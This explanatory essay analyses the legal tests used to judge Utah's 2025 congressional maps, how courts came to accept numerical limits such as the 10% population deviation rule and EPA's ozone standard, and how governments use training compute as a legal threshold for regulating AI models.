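Like Michigan, Utah began with a rule that named no particular measure. In November 2018, voters passed Proposition 4, which created an independent redistricting commission and banned maps that "purposefully or unduly" favor a party. Mapmakers had to follow a ranked list of neutral criteria, starting with equal population, keeping cities whole, keeping counties whole, and compactness. To check for partisan favoritism, they had to use "the best available data and scientific and statistical methods, including measures of partisan symmetry".

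*Ruling and Order* (Gibson, 2025) recounts that the legislature repealed the initiative, Proposition 4, in 2020 and replaced it with a law whose ban on gerrymandering bound only the commission. In 2021 the legislature rejected the commission's maps and enacted its own, which divided Salt Lake County, where Utah's Democrats are concentrated, among all four congressional districts. The Utah Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that legislators may not impair an initiative that reforms the government without a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law. In August 2025 Dianna Gibson, the trial judge in the case, restored Proposition 4 and struck down the 2021 map. On October 6, the legislature passed a replacement, known as Map C, together with S.B. 1011, a statute specifying how to judge it.

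### The steps of the statutory test

The first draft of S.B. 1011 relied on partisan bias alone. Legislators added the other tests in the last few days before the vote. For a congressional map, the final version came down to five steps:

1. Average the parties' vote shares in recent statewide races, and calculate each district's share from the same races.
2. Shift every district by the same number of points until the state is tied. The map passes the partisan bias test only if each party then wins exactly half the seats, which in Utah means two each.
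3. Calculate the mean-median difference, which may not exceed 2 points.
4. Generate at least 4,000 maps that follow the legal criteria, throw out every one that fails the partisan bias test, and check that the proposed map is within the normal range of those that remain.
5. To test for partisan intent, calculate the map's ranked marginal deviation. This means ordering its districts from least to most Republican and measuring how far they are from the typical district of the same rank in the ensemble. A map that deviates more than 95% of the simulated maps fails.

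A map that passed steps 2 to 4 did not "unduly" favor a party, and courts could consider only the results of these tests. Anyone who alleged deliberate favoritism needed clear and convincing evidence. The statute defined undue favoritism as failing both the symmetry tests and the mean-median test. This left a gap, because a map that failed one and passed the other was neither unlawful by definition nor protected.

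Step 4 removed most of the value of an ensemble, because the remaining maps would no longer be typical of what neutral criteria produce. None of the six experts who testified reported ever filtering an ensemble this way.

The partisan bias test applied only to congressional maps. Gibson found that the legislature's maps for its own two chambers would have failed the test because they favored Republicans. Sean Trende, the elections analyst who drew Map C, had told legislators that the test was much more useful for chambers with many districts.

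### Why a simulated tie misfires

Democrats had received about 34% of the vote in recent statewide races, so simulating a tie means subtracting about 16 points from the Republicans in every district. Democrats then carry each district where Republicans had less than about 66%. A map passes only if it has exactly two such districts.

Maps that give Democrats a seat in ordinary elections rarely have two districts that are less Republican than the state as a whole. If one district is 43% Republican, the other three must average about 73% to match the statewide figure. If one of those three is below 66%, the last two must average more than 77%. The test rewards a mapmaker for cracking Democrats, as Map C does. Map C passes because it splits the Democrats of northern Salt Lake County between two districts. Both are less Republican than the state, but on past votes Republicans would win even the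 closer one with 56%.

This is the Utah paradox, which DeFord and colleagues described years before the statute. They studied recent votes in Utah, Texas and North Carolina and warned against relying on symmetry scores in the redistricting that followed the 2020 census. The mean-median difference has much the same flaw. With four districts, the median depends on the middle two, which are safely Republican under any ordinary map of Utah. A mapmaker can therefore improve the score by moving Democratic voters into those two districts without giving the party any chance of winning them.

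Andrew Gelman and Gary King, who developed the partisan bias measure, had limited it to competitive systems, where each party has won a majority of seats or votes at least once in the previous two decades. Utah's Democrats had not won a majority of the congressional vote in 35 years. Jonathan Katz, the legislature's expert on the measure, had written with colleagues that symmetry's promise to a minority party "seems empty" where the other party is confident of its majority. He also conceded that the mean-median difference is inappropriate in a state that one party dominates. He offered no opinion on S.B. 1011 or any of the maps.

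The political scientist Jowei Chen, testifying for the voters who had sued, generated 10,000 maps that followed Proposition 4's criteria in their ranked order. One district leaned Democratic on 9,993 of them, and none did on the other seven. Only five of the 9,993 maps with a Democratic district passed the partisan bias test, compared with six of the seven without one.

Chen called the test "effectively just a filter for whether or not a plan has a Democratic district". This is slightly too strong, because five of the 11 maps that passed had a Democratic district. Map 2 also had one. The voters' mapping expert made it by adjusting Map C to divide fewer cities and to remove an extra division of Utah County. It passed the partisan bias test and narrowly failed the mean-median test.

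### Four ensembles, four baselines

The legislature's experts had ensembles too, and these gave a very different picture of what a normal map of Utah looks like.

| Ensemble | Maps | With a Democratic district | Passed partisan bias | Passing maps with a Democratic district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, for the voters | 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 5 of 11 |
| ALARM, an academic project from 2021 | 6,000 | 45% | 53% | 4% |
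| Trende's "Base" set, for the legislature | 100,000 | 60% | 41% | 16% |
| Michael Barber, for the legislature | 50,000 | about half | – | 6.5% |

A map with four Republican districts is an outlier in Chen's ensemble but not in the other three. All four ensembles cover the same state and voters, so the difference comes mainly from the rules the analysts gave their programs.

County lines mattered most. All of Chen's maps had three county divisions, the fewest possible. The most common number in Trende's Base set was eight, because he had told the program to ignore the boundaries of five counties, including Salt Lake County. Barber, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, told his program to avoid splitting every county except Salt Lake County. As a result, 64% of his maps divided that county among all four districts, and fewer than 2% kept it to two. When a program ignores the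 boundary around a party's main stronghold, it mixes that party's voters with voters from elsewhere, and each district comes to resemble the state as a whole, which in Utah makes every district Republican.

Trende's report said that all his maps were contiguous, but nearly half of the Base maps had at least one district in separate pieces. Of the fully contiguous maps, 34.5% had four Republican districts, compared with 75% of the maps where all four districts were in pieces. Barber's 50,000 maps included only 14,668 different ones, and one map appeared 113 times in a row. He argued that the program repeated maps because they met the criteria well. Some repetition is normal with this technique, which copies promising partial maps, but this much suggests that the program was exploring only a small part of the possibilities. The ALARM maps were flawed because their makers had followed the 2020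 law that Gibson had struck down.

Gibson accepted only Chen's ensemble. A dispute over a baseline is easier to settle when the law specifies what the baseline should contain, and Proposition 4 ranked the criteria and required mapmakers to satisfy them "to the greatest extent practicable". Gibson therefore did not have to choose between theories of fairness.

The Utah State Legislature's *Legislative Defendants' Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* argues that the ranked criteria still left legislators free to balance competing interests. Trende thought Chen's maps were "too compact for what real people were thinking when they were drawing". A set of maps that come close to minimizing splits is a stricter baseline than one that includes every map a reasonable legislature might defend. Chen partly answered this objection with Trende's own maps. Among those with four or fewer county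 divisions, Map C's least Republican district also falls outside the normal range. The finding therefore depended on taking the county criterion seriously, but not on using Chen's program.

### The legislature's case

The legislature's argument from the wording of Proposition 4, which doesn't define "unduly" or "best available", was better than its argument from ensembles. Gibson herself had written in August that the proposition's general language left legislators discretion over which methods to use. The legislature presented S.B. 1011 as a good-faith effort to define vague terms. In 2022, North Carolina's legislators had aimed for published numbers, but the judges also weighed other evidence. A statute that fixes the formula and the cutoff in advance prevents that.

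The choice of measure also had academic support. Proposition 4 mentions partisan symmetry by name, and in 2020 Katz, King and Elizabeth Rosenblatt had argued that none of the rival measures captures it. Proposition 4 also bans favoring either party and does not promise Democrats a seat, so a legislator could reasonably object that eliminating Democratic districts is not grounds for rejecting a test. The legislature's lawyers argued that the voters' two proposed maps were themselves gerrymanders favoring Democrats.

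Gibson replied that discretion to choose the best method does not include choosing one that defeats the law's purpose. She noted that Proposition 4 uses the plural "measures" and that voters in 2018 could not have relied on a 2020 article. She also pointed out that courts in other states apply similar wording without a formula, and that legislators could still argue in court that partisan bias was the best method.

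The judge borrowed a standard from the Ohio Supreme Court, under which favoritism is undue when it exceeds what neutral criteria would produce given where people live. Democrats therefore have no right to a seat as such, and a Republican sweep would be lawful if neutral maps usually produced one, as they produce a Democratic sweep in Massachusetts. This answers the entitlement objection well, but it makes the case depend entirely on which ensemble of maps is the baseline. With the ALARM maps, a Republican sweep would have looked normal.

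### What the judge used instead

Gibson accepted the efficiency gap, a properly built ensemble, and two simpler measures to compare with the ensemble. One is the Republican vote share in the least Republican district. The other is the standard deviation of the district vote shares, which is unusually low when a mapmaker has spread a concentrated minority across the state. The table compares Map C with the voters' two proposals.

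| | Map C | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share in least Republican district | 56% | 43% | 47% |
| Efficiency gap | 11.7% for Republicans | 2.4% for Democrats | 0.8% for Democrats |
| Standard deviation of vote shares | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.137 |
| Partisan bias test | pass | fail | pass |
| Mean-median difference (limit 2) | 1.45 | 5.82 | 2.38 |
| Ranked marginal deviation, against Chen's maps | fail | pass | fail |

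The efficiency gap was the weakest part of this evidence. In a state with four seats, each is worth 25 percentage points, and the score depends heavily on the choice of elections. The voters' expert, Christopher Warshaw, counted the 2022 Senate race, treating the independent Evan McMullin as the Democrat. Barber left it out and got a gap of 18%. Even that is less than one seat, far below the two-seat threshold that Stephanopoulos and McGhee had proposed for congressional maps. Gibson relied instead on a historical comparison, in which Map C was more biased than 80% of congressional maps from the past 50 years in states with at least four districts.

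The ensemble evidence was much stronger. In the middle 95% of Chen's maps, the least Republican district was between 42.6% and 45.5% Republican, compared with 56% on Map C. Map C even failed the legislature's own test of partisan intent when Gibson used Chen's ensemble. Its ranked marginal deviation was higher than that of 99.99% of the simulated maps.

She also had evidence about how legislators produced the map. Proposition 4 bars them from considering partisan data, but Trende had drawn Map C with each precinct's partisan score on his screen. He had also drawn a map with a district based in northern Salt Lake County, but the committee's chairs never made that map public.

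Experts on both sides opposed relying on a single test. Katz said he would not depend on "one or two knife-edge, bright-line rules". S.B. 1011 used symmetry as a pass-or-fail rule, but in a 2023 reply to DeFord and colleagues, Katz and his coauthors had defended symmetry partly by saying that scholars don't use it that way. Barber's report listed a weakness in every measure and recommended comparing several of them with a neutral ensemble and interpreting the results together.

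A judge who reads several measures together still has to decide how extreme a result must be to count against a map. Gibson treated Map C's failure of the ranked marginal deviation test as evidence of intent, but found that Map 2, which also failed, showed no sign of favoritism. She explained that Map 2 was a much less distant outlier and that the test no longer bound her. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell the next mapmaker how far an outlier a map can be. The uncertainty did no harm here, because Map C was extreme on every measure she trusted except perhaps the efficiency gap, and because she chose Map 1, which scored better than Map 2 on most of them.

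### The 2026 election

Gibson issued her preliminary order on November 10, 2025, the last day before election officials needed a map. The legislature appealed, and opponents of the new map also sued in federal court, but Utah used Map 1 in 2026. Before the June primaries, *Redrawn US House map in Utah sets up heated Democratic primary* (Schoenbaum, 2026) described one district as solidly left-leaning and reported that the other three were considered safely Republican. Republican lawmakers were still weighing whether to ask voters to weaken the redistricting commission, according to *McAdams win could give Utah lawmakers pause on reviving redistricting fight* (Higgins, 2026).

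In November 2026, Utah's congressional vote swung further toward Democrats than any other state's (Alberty, 2026, *Utah's congressional vote totals swung farther left than any other state*), but Democrats won only one seat. Journalists then made overlays, which add up the 2026 votes within the districts of maps not used in that election. *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat* (Schott, 2026) found that the legislature's map would have given Democrats two seats. *How the blue wave would have hit Utah’s old congressional map* (Schott, 2026) found that Democrats would have led in two districts on the 2021 map, and that the margin in all four districts would have been within three points.

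If all four districts were that close, the state was within three points of a tie. A year earlier, Gibson had said that a tied election "simply does not occur in Utah". The partisan bias test had also correctly implied how many seats Democrats would win in such an election, two under Map C and one under Map 1.

The result would also have reversed under the efficiency gap. The efficiency gap equals partisan bias when the vote is tied, so with the 2026 votes it would be about 25% in the Republicans' favor under Map 1 and close to zero under Map C. Trende had warned at the hearing that past statewide results were a poor guide because Democrats had often done better in Utah's congressional races. Gibson preferred Warshaw's reply that national politics now made it hard for them to do so. The election suggests she should have given Trende's objection more weight.

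A score computed from past elections measures how a map would have treated the voters of those years, but it can't establish that a district is safe. A party that cracks the other party's voters wins more districts by smaller margins, so it can lose those districts in a large enough swing. Analysts call a map that backfires this way a dummymander. This is not the usual outcome, even in a bad year for the party that drew the map. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, concluded that North Carolina's new map may have been a dummymander, but that redrawn maps helped Republicans in Texas and Florida.

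The overlay is also weaker evidence than a real result because it assumes that people would have voted the same way in different districts with different candidates. Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, lists reasons to doubt such comparisons across the country: incumbents lose some of their advantage when they face new voters, a different district might have attracted a different challenger, and redistricting decisions may themselves affect turnout. In Utah, ambitious Democrats had concentrated on the one seat they expected to win. Under Map C they would have had no such seat, and both parties would have campaigned elsewhere. The margins on the 2021 map were small enough that any of these differences could have changed who won.

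One close election also doesn't make a tie the right basis for judging a map. Republicans had won every statewide race in the statute's index for 25 years, nearly always by more than 20 points. With votes like those, Democrats would win no seats under Map C and one under Map 1. S.B. 1011 judged partisan bias entirely by a tied election, while the averages Gibson relied on gave almost no weight to one. A better method would score a map across a range of possible elections, weighted by how likely each is, although experts would then disagree about the weights.

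The overlay is weak evidence of the legislature's intent, because its mapmaker could only work with the votes already cast. It also lacks a neutral baseline. Testing whether Map C would have treated Democrats unusually well in 2026 would require applying that year's votes to Chen's 10,000 maps. If most of them still produced a single Democratic seat, Map C would be an outlier again, this time in the Democrats' favor.

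## Two numerical limits that courts accepted: equal district populations and the ozone standard

Nobody in the Utah litigation disputed that the state's four congressional districts must have nearly equal populations. Federal judges created that rule in the 1960s and still enforce it, even though *Rucho* keeps them from limiting partisan advantage. Courts have also upheld a limit on ozone in the air that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose over nearby values, although the agency could not identify a level below which ozone is harmless.

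### How 10% became the line

By the early 1960s, many states had not redrawn their legislative districts for decades. In Alabama, some state senators represented about 41 times as many people as others, and about a quarter of the population could elect a majority of either chamber. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Supreme Court held that states must make "an honest and good faith effort" to draw legislative districts as nearly equal in population as practicable. The Court didn't set a numerical limit, and Alabama's districts were so unequal that it didn't need one to decide the case.

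Courts now measure inequality by the maximum deviation, which is the gap in population between the largest and smallest districts as a percentage of the average district's population. Suppose four districts have 104,000, 101,000, 99,000 and 96,000 residents. The average is 100,000 and the gap between the largest and smallest is 8,000, so the maximum deviation is 8%.

The Supreme Court's *Harris v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2016) lists the cases that produced the 10% line. In 1973, the justices did not require Connecticut to justify a deviation of 8% or Texas to justify one of 9.9%. Ten years later, in *Brown v. Thomson*, they described deviations under 10% as minor. The figure is a round number just above the largest deviation they had already excused, rather than one derived from a theory of how much inequality voters should tolerate.

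The Court holds congressional districts to a much stricter standard. On the day it decided *Brown*, it also struck down New Jersey's congressional map in *Karcher v. Daggett*. The map's largest and smallest districts differed by 3,674 people, or 0.7%. New Jersey argued that the census was less accurate than that, but the legislature had rejected plans with smaller differences and couldn't give a good reason. In *Tennant v. Jefferson County* (2012), the Court upheld a West Virginia map with a deviation of 0.79%, although legislators had seen a plan whose districts differed by a single person. The Court accepted the larger deviation because West Virginia, unlike New Jersey, had good reasons for it. The state had wanted to keep counties whole, avoid pitting incumbents against each other and move few voters between districts.

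### A presumption and not a safe harbor

The Court's 10% rule is a presumption that either side can rebut, not a safe harbor that protects every map under 10% whatever its purpose. Above 10%, the state has to justify the inequality, which it can sometimes do. In *Brown*, the Court let Wyoming give a thinly populated county its own representative even though the map's maximum deviation was 89%. Below 10%, challengers must prove, in the Supreme Court's words, that it is "more probable than not" that illegitimate factors predominated.

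After the 2000 census, Georgia's Democrats assumed that legislative maps under the 10% line were safe from legal challenge. They drew maps with maximum population deviations of 9.98%, putting too few people in districts in Democratic areas and too many in districts in Republican suburbs. This gave Democratic voters more seats per person. A federal court struck the maps down, and the Supreme Court affirmed in *Cox v. Larios* (2004), two months after it failed to agree on any test for partisan gerrymandering in *Vieth*.

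The pattern in Arizona looked similar. An independent commission there started with a legislative map whose population deviation was 4.07%, then raised the deviation to 8.8% over the objections of its two Republican members. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the map, although it accepted that almost all the Democratic-leaning districts probably had too few people and almost all the Republican-leaning ones too many. The commission had been trying to preserve ten districts in which minority voters could elect their preferred candidates, so that the Justice Department would approve the map under the Voting Rights Act. Minority voters mostly supported Democrats, which could explain the pattern without a partisan motive.

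The justices added that challenges to deviations under 10% would succeed "only rarely, in unusual cases". *Opinion analysis* (Howe, 2016) noted that they had left open how improper a mapmaker's conduct must be for a challenge to succeed. A post on the Election Law Blog concluded that the decision "mostly restores the 10 percent safe harbor" and gives mapmakers more room for partisan games. That is a fair description of the practical effect, since a legislature that stays under 10% and can document another reason for its choices faces little legal risk. But the Georgia case shows that staying under 10% does not guarantee that a map will be upheld.

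### Residents or voters

The Court has never fully settled whom to count. The table adds eligible voters to the four-district example.

| District | Residents | Compared with average | Eligible voters | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 104,000 | +4% | 54,000 | −10% |
| B | 101,000 | +1% | 72,000 | +20% |
| C | 99,000 | −1% | 48,000 | −20% |
| D | 96,000 | −4% | 66,000 | +10% |
| Maximum deviation | | 8% | | 40% |

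A Texas state Senate map had a maximum deviation of about 8% by residents but more than 40% by eligible voters, because some districts had more children and noncitizens than others. Two Texans in districts with many eligible voters sued, arguing that their votes counted for less. In *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), the Court held that Texas could count residents, since legislators represent everyone who lives in their districts. It declined to decide whether a state may count eligible voters instead.

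A map often can't give people equal representation, which requires counting residents, and also give votes equal weight, which requires counting voters. The efficiency gap and partisan bias conflict in the same kind of way. The choice of whom to count has caused little trouble because every state was already using total population when the Court ruled. The 10% limit depends on that convention, and a state that counted a different population would reopen the question.

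### Why 0.08 parts per million

Ozone forms near the ground when pollution from cars, power plants and solvents reacts in sunlight. It makes people cough, aggravates asthma and can damage the lungs. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must set the standard for such pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and must review it every five years.

In 1997, EPA replaced an ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million (ppm), averaged over one hour, with a limit of 0.08 ppm averaged over eight hours. Its panel of scientific advisers unanimously supported the switch to an eight-hour average. Newer studies had found effects from six to eight hours of exposure, and the one-hour limit protected people unevenly. Among nine urban areas that met it, estimated eight-hour exposure at worrying levels would have varied almost a hundredfold.

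Of the eight advisers who gave a personal view, three preferred a threshold of 0.08, three preferred 0.09, one would have accepted either, and one favored 0.09 to 0.10. The panel told EPA that no "bright line" separated the options and that the choice was a policy judgment.

EPA estimated what would happen to the 3.1 million children who were active outdoors in the nine areas if each area just met the limit.

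| Children affected each year | Limit of 0.08 | Limit of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to 0.08 ppm or more during moderate exertion | about 100,000 | over 300,000 |
| Moderate loss of lung function (15% or more) | 180,000 | 250,000 |
| Large loss of lung function (20% or more) | 58,000 | 97,000 |
| Moderate or severe pain on a deep breath | 27,000 | 41,000 |

Opponents of the change argued that under the looser limit, a moderate loss of lung function would affect 8% of these children instead of 6%, and asthma admissions in New York City would rise by only 0.3%. EPA looked at the number of children rather than the percentages and decided the difference was large enough to matter. It also gave weight to possible long-term lung damage, which it could not estimate.

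Some commenters replied that the same reasoning supported 0.07. EPA gave three reasons for stopping at 0.08. None of its advisers had supported a lower limit. The best-established effects were temporary, particularly below 0.08, while the more serious ones were uncertain. And 0.07 was closer to the peaks that natural sources occasionally produce, so a region might violate the limit because of natural ozone.

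The agency's early estimates did suggest that most of the benefit came from the first step. In seven of the areas, about 3 to 7% of the children would have been exposed to 0.08 ppm or more with a limit of 0.09, at most 1% with a limit of 0.08 and almost none with a limit of 0.07. But this is partly because the estimates left out any harm below 0.08 ppm. EPA counted exposures only from that level upward because it was the lowest concentration researchers had tested for six to eight hours.

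### "How tall? How heavy?"

Trucking companies, other businesses and several states sued. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), two of the three judges ruled that EPA had read the Clean Air Act in a way that gave the agency unconstitutional lawmaking power. Congress may delegate decisions to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The judges thought EPA was considering sensible factors, such as the severity and certainty of harm and the number of people affected, but they compared it to an agency that is told to pick out "big guys" and announces that it will go by height and weight, without giving a cutoff.

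The appeals court rejected each of EPA's reasons for choosing 0.08. More pollution does more harm at every level, so the argument for 0.08 over 0.09 would also justify 0.07, and eventually zero. Effects are always less certain at lower levels, so the argument against 0.07 could also have justified refusing to go below the levels in London's killer fog of 1952, which caused about 4,000 deaths. The advisers' agreement didn't justify the choice, because they hadn't explained it. EPA also argued that 0.07 was closer to natural ozone peaks, but the same was true of 0.08 compared with 0.09.

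The last reason was better than the others. The dissenting judge, David Tatel, pointed out that only one natural reading fell between 0.07 and 0.08, so human activity would almost certainly be the cause if a region exceeded 0.08. The D.C. Circuit majority conceded that a rule of never setting a limit below what every region could achieve might be a sound interpretation of the law, but EPA had not explicitly adopted that rule. The court sent the standard back and told the agency to find a principle that would limit its own choices.

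### The Supreme Court's answer

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), all nine Supreme Court justices disagreed with the lower court on this point. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, interpreted "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, and held that this was enough guidance. The Court had never required a statute to contain a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much. It had upheld a law that let officials recover "excess profits" from wartime contractors without specifying how much profit was excessive, and another that let the attorney general ban drugs to avoid an "imminent hazard". In its history it had found only two statutes too vague, both in 1935. Scalia also thought the lower court's remedy made no sense, because if Congress had failed to supply a principle, an agency that invented one would be exercising the very power it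 wasn't supposed to have.

Three years after the ozone ruling, Scalia demanded precision in *Vieth*. The two positions are consistent if precision matters less than who makes the choice. Congress had assigned the ozone decision to EPA, but in Scalia's view nobody had given judges the authority to decide about gerrymandering.

The Supreme Court also held that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets the standard, which makes any particular number harder to explain. An agency that could weigh costs might stop where a further reduction was no longer worth the cost, but EPA had to choose a stopping point with neither costs nor a harmless level to guide it. Justice Breyer wrote in a separate opinion that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, and that people call football equipment safe at a level of risk they would never accept in drinking water. He suggested that EPA could therefore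 consider how much risk the public ordinarily tolerates in a given setting, how severe the harm is, and how many people it affects. This approach is reasonable, but two careful administrators could follow it and arrive at different numbers.

The case then returned to the same three D.C. Circuit judges, who unanimously upheld the standard in *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), in an opinion by Tatel. They asked whether EPA's choice was reasonable and supported by the record. A court following that approach doesn't resolve disagreements between experts, and it can uphold a number even if the evidence would also have supported a different one.

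### From 0.08 to 0.070

EPA still had to consider, as the judges had ordered, whether reducing ozone pollution might cause more skin cancer and cataracts, because ozone blocks some ultraviolet light. In *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2003), the agency kept the limit at 0.08 because it judged any such effect to be very small and too uncertain to justify a looser limit.

According to EPA's *Timeline of Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*, the agency lowered the level to 0.075 ppm in 2008 and to 0.070 ppm in 2015, and kept it there in 2020. The 2008 change lowered the real limit by 0.009 ppm instead of 0.005, because under the 1997 rule a reading of 0.084 rounded down to 0.08 and passed. That rounding had added 0.004 ppm to the limit, almost half the distance between the two levels that divided the advisers.

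EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone*, proposed in 2010 under President Obama, would have replaced the 2008 limit with one between 0.060 and 0.070. Obama had the agency withdraw the proposal in 2011, citing the burden of regulation on a recovering economy. Costs can affect when EPA acts, even though the law bars the agency from considering them when it sets the limit.

The 2015 standard is still in force. Headwaters Wire's *EPA redesignates Detroit area to attainment of 2015 ozone standards* (2026) reported that EPA ruled on December 1, 2026, that the Detroit area now meets it. In 1997, the agency rejected the current limit as stricter than public health required.

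### What courts now ask of an agency

A court reviewing an agency's threshold first decides what the statute allows. Until 2024, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now interpret the law for themselves. But the Court recognized that Congress can give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". Judges then enforce the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. The Clean Air Act leaves the level of an air standard to "the judgment of the Administrator". After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves whether EPA may consider costs, but EPA would still choose between 0.08 and 0.09.

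The Court has also required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a new power of great economic or political importance, as in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). An agency that stretched an old, general statute to cover a major new subject could therefore lose before a court examined the numerical limit it had set.

Courts can also review an agency's reasoning strictly. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked a plan to reduce ozone that drifts across state lines. EPA had worked out which pollution controls were cost-effective on the assumption that 23 states would take part, but lower courts had since put the plan on hold in about half of them. The Court objected that EPA hadn't adequately explained why the same controls would still make sense, but it didn't choose a different cutoff for cost-effectiveness.

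In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court again declined to require a number in a statute. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, and challengers argued that Congress had to cap the amount. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could instead tell the Federal Communications Commission to raise a "sufficient" amount, meaning neither too little nor too much. Kagan's reasoning for the majority closely resembles Scalia's in *Whitman*. The three dissenters would have enforced stricter limits on delegation.

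Courts have continued to uphold air standards. In 2024, EPA lowered its limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026), citing a Harvard tracker, reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the stricter limit in June 2026. A standard also binds the agency that set it. *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules* (Silva, 2026) reported that a judge ruled in July that EPA had broken the law by failing to put the particle limit into effect, and gave the agency until early 2027 to identify the areas that exceed the limit.

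### Why these numbers lasted

People in the ozone dispute largely agreed about what to measure, since everyone wanted less lung damage and they disagreed about how much less. There was no such agreement about district populations in 1964. Many states had deliberately given sparsely populated counties extra seats, much as the US Senate does for small states. *Reynolds* rejected that idea of representation, and agreement came later. Prior agreement therefore can't explain why courts accepted both limits. Simple arithmetic isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the efficiency gap is nearly as easy to calculate.

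Politics helped the equal-population rule survive. Opponents tried to overturn *Reynolds* with a constitutional amendment, but it failed in the Senate, and new elections soon replaced many of the legislators who had benefited from the old districts with ones who owed their seats to the new rule. Legislators also gave up little by following the rule, because a party can give every district the same population and still gerrymander, as Maryland's Democrats did. The limits in Missouri, Ohio and North Carolina, by contrast, directly threatened the party in power.

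The Court treats equal population as the goal, so any departure needs a reason, and the 10% line only determines when a state must give one. A threshold for gerrymandering would have to separate a lawful amount of partisan advantage from an excessive one. The ozone standard draws that kind of line for pollution. Courts upheld it because Congress had told an agency to choose the limit, and because the agency had published its evidence, explained why it rejected higher and lower values, and had to reconsider the limit every five years.

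## Training compute as a legal threshold for AI models

Regulators have no instrument that directly measures how dangerous an AI model is, so several governments have set thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. They use compute as a proxy because more of it has usually produced more capable models, which can do more damage.

### Counting the operations

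A language model consists of parameters, numbers that a computer adjusts during training. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and the computer keeps correcting the parameters. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections takes about four more. This gives a standard estimate:

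Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations to train. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward the total.

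The hardware provides a second estimate. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. If the chips reach 40% of that speed in practice, 10,000 chips would need about 16 weeks to train the example model.

Heim and Koessler explain why a training compute threshold appeals to regulators. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The calculation takes little work, and a company that rents out chips can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares small companies. Compute leaves much less room for dispute than efficiency gaps did in North Carolina.

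People disagree more about which operations belong in the total. After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, apart from one small robotics model, no more than about 14%. They wrote before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Even then, the estimates they cited suggested that improvements made after pretraining could raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If a model used 2 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining, adding 14% would bring the count to 2.3 × 10²⁵, yet the model might perform like one that used between 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶. Counting later training may therefore capture only a small part of its effect.

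### The EU's presumption and the American definitions

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Companies had to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, above that threshold. They also had to report how they protected it from theft and share the results of safety tests. No model on the market at the time had used that much compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model that the research group Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded the threshold.

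The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Models with such capabilities are among those the Act classifies as having "systemic risk" and subjects to extra duties, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

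The developer can then try to show that the model is less capable than the leading ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as parameter count, dataset size and the kinds of input and output. It may change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Developers of designated or presumed models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

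California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their strictest rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Illinois has adopted the same definition and that a bipartisan draft bill in the US House would make it federal.

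| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for the strictest rules | $500 million |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure them | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
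| Highly capable model below the threshold | Commission can designate it | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| In force | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

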